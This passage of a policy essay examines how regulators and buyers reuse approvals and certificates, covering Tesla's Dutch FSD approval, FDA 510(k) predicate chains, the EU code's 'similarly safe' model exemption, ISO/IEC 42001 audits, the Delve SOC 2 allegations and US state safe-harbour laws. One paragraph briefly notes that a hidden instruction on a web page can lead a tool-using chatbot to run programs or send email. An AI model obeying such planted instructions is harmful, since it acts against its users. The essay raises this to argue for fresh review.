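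Driver monitoring is harder to judge. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Owners had fooled the monitoring with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. These cases involved the American version, and Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before using theirs. But RDW argues mainly that the system is safe because the car watches the driver strictly. That argument is much weaker if the same tricks work in Europe, and RDW could settle the question by publishing whether it tried them.

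Whether RDW was lenient remains disputed. Its review took far longer than the few days that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. RDW also ran its own tests on real roads, so it does not look like the kind of weak reviewer that only reads the developer's documents. The doubts are about its independence and the standard it applied, and outsiders can't resolve them while the methods and results stay secret. Tesla needed only one authority to endorse the system before the others could accept it, which gives any manufacturer a reason to look for a sympathetic one. Although this doesn't prove that RDW was sympathetic, it is a good reason to ask for more openness from whichever authority goes first.

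### The vote in December

As of 5 December 2026, the committee has not voted. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that the committee had discussed the system twice by October without deciding, and that the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to the 7th and finally to the 15th. Tessier reported that a draft agenda published on 26 November was the first to mention a possible vote.

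The twelve countries that allow the system have only about 29% of the EU's population. Adding Germany would raise this to about 47%, and adding France as well would raise it to 62%. Tesla would still need at least one more country, about the size of Romania or larger. Accepting the system at home also doesn't commit a country to voting for it, as Traficom said of Finland, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*. Schock reports that Sweden intends to vote no as long as the system can exceed the speed limit at all. France considered the system not safe enough in the summer and has since begun testing it on public roads.

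According to Jakobi, the Netherlands submitted a revised list of modifications on 10 November, but the Commission has written that all parties involved consider further technical changes necessary to address safety concerns. If those parties include RDW, the original reviewer also thinks the system needs more work before it is ready for the whole EU. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, still hopes for approval in December.

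If governments rely mainly on the Dutch research, as Claims Journal reports many are doing, a vote in favour would add little evidence of safety. The French road tests are probably the best chance of getting evidence from outside the Dutch file, especially if France publishes what it measured and what it would have counted as a failure.

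## Approval by comparison with an earlier system

The exemption behind Tesla's approval depended on a comparison with systems that follow the ordinary rules, and RDW ran long tests to make that comparison. In other schemes, comparison replaces much of the testing. A developer shows that its new system resembles one already on the market, and the regulator accepts it largely for that reason. Such an approval can't be much stronger evidence of safety than the original review, and it is weaker evidence if the two systems are only loosely similar.

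### How small differences add up

Suppose a regulator accepts any new X-ray program whose catch rate is no more than 2 percentage points below that of a program it has already approved.

| Program | Compared with | Change | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (full review on adults, fixed machines) | | 95% |
| B | A | Retrained model | 93% |
| C | B | Also reads images from portable machines | 91% |
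| D | C | Also reads images of children | 89% |

Every comparison satisfies the rule, yet D misses 110 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs, while A misses 50. D would also fail the 90% standard that A passed. A's reviewers never assessed its use with portable machines or children, so their work provides no evidence about these two main uses of D.

The regulator could limit the decline by comparing every program with A, in which case C would fail. Some decline would still go undetected, because small differences are hard to measure. If a laboratory tests two such programs on different sets of images, each with 240 collapsed lungs, the difference between their catch rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a real drop of that size could easily be mistaken for chance.

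Faults that nobody measures can also build up. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of adding a serious fault that the comparison misses. If a deep review left A with a risk of 1.2%, D's risk is about 9.8%, close to the 10% that systems had before any review in the earlier example. If a shallow review left A with a risk of 8.6%, D's risk is about 16.5%. Years of use may reveal some faults, but only if someone connects the harm with the program, and a missed collapsed lung can look like ordinary human error.

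### The American 510(k) route

Most medical AI reaches the US market through this kind of comparison, called a 510(k) after a section of the federal law on food, drugs and cosmetics. The manufacturer names a predicate, an earlier device legally on the US market, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

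The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device. Some chains go back to devices that were on sale before May 1976, when the modern rules began. US law excludes a device as a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it in breach of the rules, but a device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still be used.

The two main alternatives to 510(k) are De Novo, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate, and premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. AI developers rarely use either. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of all 903 AI products that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 (97%) had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo.

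In a 510(k) review, the FDA can ask for test results as well as a comparison of the two product descriptions. The maker of an X-ray program would normally have to run it on stored images that experts had labelled. But as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, clearance does not require prospective testing in people, which follows new patients while doctors use the device. Stored images can show whether the program spots a collapsed lung, but not whether patients get treated sooner or whether radiologists start to neglect the images that the program leaves at the bottom of the queue.

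The predicate may also work quite differently from the new device. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated, in the first generation, from devices that did not use AI. A program that measures the heart on a scan can fairly be compared with older software that makes the same measurement. But an older program that follows fixed rules can't have learned the quirks of one hospital's images, so its safety record is weak evidence that a trained model will work at another hospital.

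### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee and colleagues examined recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to a summary from the American Hospital Association, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of the devices (about 6%) had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults could have been found beforehand.

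MedTech Dive reported that devices whose makers had tested them clinically, on past records or on new patients, had fewer recalls. Tinglong Dai, the Johns Hopkins professor who led the study, told the publication that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials: "it's not required, and so people don't do it". According to Optometry Times (2025), 40% of recalled devices from privately held companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public ones. The researchers suggest that investors may be pressing public companies to launch early, but they say this needs further study.

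A more recent analysis of 903 AI devices by Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) similarly found that those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high as others, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no effect.

These studies give good reasons to want clinical evidence, but they are weaker evidence against 510(k) itself. With 97% of devices on one route, too few took the others for a useful comparison. Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no study. Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how closely anyone monitors it, so an untested device with few users could have serious faults that nobody has noticed. But Dai's explanation is simple and plausible, and a company that can rely on a predicate has little commercial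 reason to pay for a trial.

### The UK's changing rule on 510(k) software

A foreign regulator that accepts an FDA 510(k) clearance also accepts the whole chain of comparisons behind it. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, at first refused to do this for AI. Its 2024 plan for recognising foreign approvals, the *Statement of policy intent*, excluded all medical software cleared by comparison with a predicate. AI software authorised through De Novo or premarket approval could qualify, but only after a shortened British assessment that covered its training and test data.

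The MHRA has since replaced that policy, and its May 2026 draft regulations drop the exclusion. They would let manufacturers use approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia to sell in Great Britain. According to the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a guide to the draft, 510(k) software above the lowest risk class could use Route 3, the most demanding of three routes. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, would have to check the American clearance, the device's British risk class, the plan for monitoring it after sale and any monitoring data from the past five years. It would also have to confirm that the case for equivalence to the predicate meets British rules, and that no difference between the two countries makes the device less safe or effective.

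Those British rules are stricter than the American ones in some respects. According to *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (Abreo, 2026), a manufacturer that wants to rely on another device's clinical data must show that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, including in design and principles of operation. Biological equivalence hardly matters for software, which doesn't touch the patient. But a manufacturer should find it hard to show that an AI program is technically equivalent to a predicate that used no AI. The rule also assumes that the earlier device has clinical data. If approved bodies insist on seeing that data, manufacturers will no longer be able to rely on a series of devices that were each approved by comparison with the one before and never tested on patients.

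The draft leaves an obvious gap by allowing clinically significant differences that the manufacturer introduced as improvements. Developers retrain models to improve them, so they could claim this exception for nearly every new version, whether or not the retraining worked. The guide's list of checks also no longer includes the training and test data, which British assessors would have examined under the 2024 plan.

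The new approach is still defensible. A ban on 510(k) software would have shut out 97% of American AI devices, including those with good clinical studies. Checking each case for equivalence is better targeted, if approved bodies do it properly. The draft also excludes devices that entered the American, Canadian or Australian market through those countries' own reliance schemes, which would prevent at least one kind of chained reliance.

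The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* puts the start of the reliance routes in mid-2028. Latham & Watkins also notes that medical software would generally stay in Class I, the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can usually declare conformity themselves. The American clearance would hardly matter for those programs, because Britain would not require an outside review.

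### Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States

A trade agreement can leave the receiving regulator with much less discretion. The text of a US-Malaysia agreement published by the White House in October 2025 requires Malaysia to accept FDA approval or clearance as "sufficient evidence" that an American-made device meets Malaysia's requirements for marketing. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority responded that acceptance does not mean automatic entry and that all devices must still be registered with it, according to CodeBlue's *No Automatic Market Entry For US Medical Devices* (2025).

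Registration would let the authority keep a list of devices and trace their suppliers. But if clearance is sufficient evidence, the authority would seem to have little basis for requesting a clinical study that the FDA had not required. The wording covers both approval and clearance, so a device that the FDA compared with a predicate is treated the same as one that went through trials. According to CodeBlue's *Trade Deal Leapfrogs US Drugs, Medical Devices Into Malaysia Market*, Malaysia must also accept audits of manufacturers' quality systems under a shared international programme without adding its own requirements.

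For many devices, this may still be better than what a smaller regulator could do alone. But Malaysia made its commitment in advance for a whole class of approvals, as part of a trade deal, and would have trouble withdrawing it for one weak group of devices.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU applies a version of the predicate idea to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each type of serious risk, such as help with biological weapons.

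A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report submitted to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes that developers know this about their own models, so in practice most reference models will come from the same company. There must also be no other good reason to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

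For the new model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks that are quick to run. These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so low scores are reassuring.

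The developer then no longer needs independent outside evaluators before release, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. It may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These duties let people outside the company check its work, so a wrong claim of similarity would also remove the best chance of discovering the error.

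The exemption makes most sense for a family of models that a company trains together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer releasing Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. If Opus can't help someone make a weapon, the smaller, less capable Haiku probably can't either. But the argument is weaker for safeguards, since a smaller model may be easier to trick into answering.

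Comparison with an older model is riskier. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's own process, which resembles the American treatment of devices from before 1976. This matters less each year, because new flagship models outscore the old ones and so can't use them as references. Newer reference models must have had a full assessment, which should prevent long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped outside evaluation has arguably not had a full assessment, and the AI Office would do well to refuse it as a reference for the next one. The Office could check comparisons individually, since the chapter's chairs said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

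### Results carried over between models

Developers were already making such comparisons when the Code appeared. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document where it normally reports safety tests, and said the model was not a frontier model. After criticism, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o, added no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had tested.

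That is a reasonable argument about dangerous abilities, but a model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still be easier to misuse. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

Anthropic reused less when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its policy required full testing only for a model notably more capable than the last fully tested one, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not. It kept Opus 4's safeguards, but still reran some of the tests and published the results. The results gave readers some evidence for the claim that little had changed, although Anthropic had both set the threshold and decided that the new model fell below it.

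### Minor updates and new abilities

Without some form of comparison, developers would have to repeat the whole review after every change. A deep review takes months, while a developer may adjust a model or its filters every few weeks. Many of these changes fix faults, and users would be left with the faulty version until reviewers had re-examined everything. Reviewers would also spend their time on minor changes, such as spelling corrections, while new systems waited.

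Medical regulators have found a partial way round this. Under the British draft, a manufacturer could submit a "pre-determined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will assess each one. Once an approved body had accepted the plan, changes within it would not trigger full recertification. The maker of the X-ray program might promise to retrain it every six months and release the new version only if it catches at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each type of machine, when tested on a fixed set of images kept out of its training data. This fixed minimum also stops the slide from A to D, since each version has to meet the same standard however well the last one did. The images will gradually go out of date, though, and someone has to keep them out of the training data.

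Such plans cover only the changes that someone foresaw. A new ability or tool can change the risk even when the model stays the same. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot that can only write text, and later lets it browse the web, run programs and send email. Its scores on a test of chemistry or hacking knowledge may not change, because the model is the same. But a mistake that used to produce a bad paragraph can now delete a customer's files, and a hidden instruction on a web page can now make the system run a program or send an email. The original review could not have found these faults, so comparison with the earlier version gives no evidence about them. The developer needs a new review of at least the parts that the tools affect.

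## Company certificates as evidence in sales, procurement and law

A certificate for how a company manages AI doesn't cover any particular version of a product, so releasing a new version doesn't invalidate it. The company can attach the same document to a bid for a chatbot, an X-ray program or a product it hasn't built yet. This is convenient for sellers, but it makes the certificate weak evidence about any one product.

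### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. According to an August 2026 article by CEPA, a policy institute, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

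The maker of the X-ray program could therefore record that the program misses two in five collapsed lungs on portable machines, decide this is acceptable because a radiologist reads every image within the hour, name someone to watch the problem, and still meet the standard. An auditor should object if nobody had assessed the risk or if staff ignored the decision, but could not fail the company for a low catch rate, because the standard doesn't set a minimum.

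The audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's policies, risk assessments and list of chosen safeguards to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must correct serious departures before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors look for evidence that the company tests its models, but they don't have to test any themselves.

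Private certifiers carry out these audits. The general rules for certifying management systems forbid them to certify a system that they helped the client build. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how certifiers decide how long an audit should take. An accreditation body can check certifiers against these rules. According to CEPA, the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. Some well-known certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

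Anthropic announced one of these certificates in January 2025, naming both the certifier, Schellman, and the body that had accredited Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had put in place a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is fair, but Anthropic also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's main elements, and a hurried reader could conclude that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves.

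CEPA is clearer about the limits of the certificate, which it says doesn't guarantee that Claude cannot be misused or that ChatGPT will give accurate answers. It also notes that Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for only parts of their AI operations, so a buyer has to check whether the product on offer is included. Yet CEPA also calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark" and concludes that the market is already deciding what counts as safe. That conclusion seems too strong, because buyers who ask for the certificate have decided which procedures they want a supplier to have, not which products are safe.

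Good procedures should still make safe products more likely. Suppose half of all companies are well run and half are badly run, and that 5% of products from the well-run companies are unsafe, compared with 15% from the badly run ones. A buyer who knows nothing about the supplier has a 10% risk of getting an unsafe product. If auditors pass 95% of the well-run companies and 60% of the badly run ones, the risk from a certified company is about 8.9%. Even a perfect audit of management, which passed every well-run company and no others, would lower the risk only to 5%, because well-run companies also make some unsafe products. Testing the product itself could lower it further.

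### The European quality-management standard

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their first standard designed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. CEPA stresses that the standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but that the two aren't interchangeable, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general and the European standard addresses specific legal duties.

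Once the European Commission formally recognises the European standard, companies that follow it will benefit from a presumption of conformity, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give. But the presumption can apply only to the duties that a standard covers, and the European standard is mainly about quality management. The presumption would not establish that a hiring tool is accurate or that its training data were suitable.

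The presumption also depends on following the standard, not on passing an outside audit. Providers of hiring, credit and education systems can assess themselves under the Act, so they could declare that they follow the standard and gain the presumption without any outside check. A regulator could still rebut it, but would first need a reason to investigate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore involve more outside checking than the presumption, but it carries less legal weight.

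CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, one for customers and one for regulators. Large companies can afford the duplication, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

### The Delve affair

Software buyers also rely heavily on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, both of which concern information security. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management standard like 42001. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Jeff Brown, a security adviser, says in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report attests only that certain controls worked during a limited time and was never meant to guarantee security.

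Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain these documents quickly. In late December 2025 somebody emailed hundreds of its clients to say that their confidential audit reports were fraudulent and were linked from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone on the internet could open. In March 2026 an anonymous writer at one of those clients, who had compared notes with others, published a long analysis of the leaked files. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms then signed them.

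The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found that 493 of them shared the same sentence about security software, and 492 shared the same grammatical mistake. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and conclusion, even though the sections where the client was meant to describe its business were still blank.

Delve (2026) denies the main accusations. *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve says the text is repeated because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls. It describes the ready-made policies and board minutes, which DeepDelver calls fake evidence, as templates that customers must review and correct.

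Shared controls are a good explanation for much of the repetition, but not for results that depend on what happened at each company. All 259 Type II reports stated that the company had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the audit period. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of making none, the chance that all 259 made none would be only about 7%. All 259 also reported no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word, so somebody almost certainly wrote these results in advance.

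The final reports may still have been accurate. The leaked files were drafts, and an auditor could have replaced the ready-made text after doing real tests. Delve says the draft report comes before the auditors' independent testing, which fits this innocent explanation but also confirms that a draft can exist before the testing is done. Comparing each client's draft with the signed report and the auditor's working papers would settle the question for that client.

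| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| A document linking to draft reports was publicly accessible | Delve's chief executive admitted it and blamed human error |
| Customers received draft reports, and policies and minutes with text already filled in | Delve confirms it and calls this normal |
| Drafts contained auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied their details | DeepDelver's finding from the leaked files |
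| Auditors signed without doing their own tests | Alleged; Delve denies it |
| Delve knowingly supplied fake evidence | Alleged; Delve denies it |

If the central allegation is true, the reports were worthless as evidence, because secure and insecure companies passed alike.

DeepDelver also describes how the client used its report. According to the article, Delve lowered its price from $15,000 to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the client's systems). The client got an automated scan instead of the test. It adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and based its answers to customers on them. Quite a few large customers ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing sound to show them. This account comes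 from one anonymous company with an interest in blaming Delve, but the company's admissions about its own conduct make it more credible.

The stricter customers found the problem by asking for the evidence behind the report, which required no knowledge of Delve or its auditors.

Delve lost much of its support within weeks. On 24 March it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. For *Doomsday for Delve*, a Gazetteer SF reporter contacted all 11 clients named in the article, and none of the handful that replied stood by the company. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed in early April that the company had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. DeepDelver had named Accorp as one of two firms that audited nearly all recent clients. Development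 Corporate, a business blog, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, though this does not necessarily mean that Accorp denies auditing Delve's customers.

None of this proves the allegations, since clients and investors may leave a company to protect their own reputations. Chio (2026) still described the allegations as unproven in May, in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on them since. Chio, who runs a company that sells checks on suppliers, adds that at least one listed company reportedly relied on a Delve report when it described itself as "SOC 2 Type II audited" in filings to the US securities regulator. If so, a report meant for business customers was also being used to reassure investors.

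### Two AI suppliers that used Delve

LiteLLM makes software that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification to business customers and that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package, which developers were downloading millions of times a day. The malicious code was designed to collect passwords and other credentials, and it stayed available for about 40 minutes.

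LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner that it used when preparing new releases. It listed three weaknesses that had made the damage worse: a shared computing environment, release credentials that never changed, and not locking the scanner to a specific version. A thorough review of security controls might well have identified the last two. But nobody has shown that a better audit would have prevented the attack, and the scanner's maker had also been hacked.

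The attack also missed some of the people most likely to have relied on the certificates. LiteLLM said its cloud service was unaffected. The victims had installed the public package, and many of them had probably never asked for a SOC 2 report. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia, the company's chief executive, announced that it would seek both approvals again with a different compliance company and was looking for independent auditors.

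In April the hosting company Vercel disclosed that hackers had got in through Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* reports that the attacker took over the employee's work account and used it to reach some of Vercel's systems. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had also handled Context.ai's security certifications. It is not clear whether anyone at Vercel had seen those certifications, and the employee may have started using the tool without checking them.

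Two incidents are weak evidence that Delve's customers were less secure than others. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so if 1% of such companies have a newsworthy breach each year, about three of them would have one in any two months. The incidents do show that a security approval can matter well beyond the company that bought it. Vercel's customers had to change their credentials because of an incident at a supplier's supplier, whose certificates they had almost certainly never seen.

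### How the law can turn a framework into protection

A company that relies on a weak certificate takes the risk itself. But when a law gives the certificate legal effect, an injured person may lose a claim because of a review that someone else chose, paid for and kept confidential.

Legislators use two main protections for developers, and people call either one a safe harbour. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, a court assumes that the developer was careful until the injured person shows otherwise. An affirmative defence is stronger, because a developer that proves it meets the conditions can escape liability even if the other side proves its case. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption may add less protection than it appears to, although a jury could give an official-sounding approval a lot of weight.

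Texas has a law of this kind, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bans certain uses of AI, such as in systems intended to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is testing, including red-teaming. Another is an internal review, as long as the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework or with another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify.

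The Texas law doesn't require a certificate or an outside reviewer, so nobody vets either. But this provision protects a company for finding the violation through its review, so a review too shallow to find anything gives it no protection. This is a better incentive than certification, because a company usually gets a certificate when the reviewer finds nothing serious. The weak point is the phrase "substantially complies", because a company can argue that it meets this standard using its own documents or a certificate of unknown depth.

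Colorado had planned a similar defence. Its 2024 AI Act would have protected companies that found and fixed a violation and complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The state repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the duty to carry out impact assessments. The defence is gone too, so a company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly to prepare for the Colorado law has lost that benefit.

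The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct errors or ask for human review. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and people whose rights a company violates cannot sue under it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The change therefore hasn't made it easier for individuals to win compensation, but it has removed a legal protection for companies, along with much of the liability they needed protection from.

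California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, accepts federal rules as a substitute only for its incident-reporting rules. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard meets the state's reporting duty by doing so, and violates California law if it doesn't.

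This is a careful form of reuse. California judges the federal rule first, can withdraw the designation, and keeps the power to punish. It does not have to vet a reviewer, because it accepts a rule rather than a reviewer's finding that a model is safe. It would be much harder to judge whether a federal test of a model was as thorough as one California might have wanted.

### Giving private verifiers' approval legal effect

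Other proposals would protect developers that pass a review by an approved private body, usually called an independent verification organisation. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, was the most ambitious. The state attorney general would have designated these bodies for renewable three-year terms. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that certified developers would have an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless they had intended the harm. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a version of the bill that instead gave them a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

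The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 is much more modest. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework under which a state agency will set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. His summary does not mention protection from lawsuits. A company could still offer a verifier's approval in court as ordinary evidence of care, and the other side could ask what the verifier had checked.

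A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. They sound closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a test of a model's behaviour. According to CIO Dive, the register will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest but might not prevent shallow audits.

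The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

An Ohio bill, *H. B. No. 628*, would create a state licence for verifiers. According to Citizen Portal, a supporter named Wilson told a committee that a draft provision would give developers who complete the verification process a rebuttable presumption in court. Wilson also expected schools and buyers of health care to prefer suppliers with a verification mark. If both happened, the same review could help a developer win a sale and later defend itself in court if the product hurt someone.

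Minnesota's legislature also has a licensing bill, which includes an advisory council and required reports (Minnesota Legislature). Fathom (2026), the main organisation promoting these laws, reported in April that Virginia had only ordered a study. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | Who vets the reviewer | Does protection depend on depth? |
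|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (in force) | Discover its own violation, in some cases while following a recognised framework | Nobody; it can review itself | Indirectly, since the review must find the violation |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Find and fix a violation, and follow a recognised framework | Nobody; it could review itself | Indirectly, as in Texas |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Follow an accepted federal rule on reporting incidents | No reviewer involved | No, but the federal rule must be at least equivalent |
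| California SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Obtain certification from a private body | The attorney general | Only through the standards set for the private body |
| California SB 813 (as signed) | No legal protection announced | A state agency | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Complete a licensed verifier's process | The state, through licences | Probably only through the licence conditions |

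Under a simple presumption, shallow and deep reviews earn the developer the same protection. A state can prevent this by setting a demanding minimum for every verifier. It would also need to check that verifiers meet the minimum in practice, because a licence based on a written plan can't show how well the verifier later works.

### The case for legal protection

Supporters want to give companies a reason to do more than the law already demands. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a version in which companies would volunteer to meet a "heightened standard of care" in an area such as children's safety and receive some protection from liability in return. This protection can also make developers more willing to look for faults. Without it, a cautious legal department may prefer not to search hard for problems, because the search creates records that an injured person's lawyer can use against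 the company.

Legal certainty is the other main attraction. Courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for AI, and a developer may learn what a jury expects only after losing a case. A named framework gives developers something definite to follow. This matters most to small companies, which can't afford to lose a large lawsuit while judges work out the standard.

Supporters also doubt that governments can do the reviewing themselves. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that the public can't rely on companies to assess themselves. Under this approach, governments would set the outcomes they want, and licensed private experts would compete to check whether products achieve them. In Ohio, Wilson compared this with Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested electrical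 goods. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a laboratory can test a toaster against a settled standard, and many AI risks don't have one yet. Competition may also make verifiers more lenient, for the same reasons that TRUSTe and Gujarat's pollution auditors were lenient.

Whether protecting approved products from legal claims improves safety depends largely on how thorough the review is. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of damage, so its maker expects to pay $2 million on average. A $600,000 repair would halve the chance and save the maker $1 million, so it makes the repair. Now suppose a shallow reviewer will approve the product as it is, and the approval blocks 80% of claims. The maker's expected payout falls to $400,000, and the repair would save it only $200,000, so the repair is no longer worth its cost.

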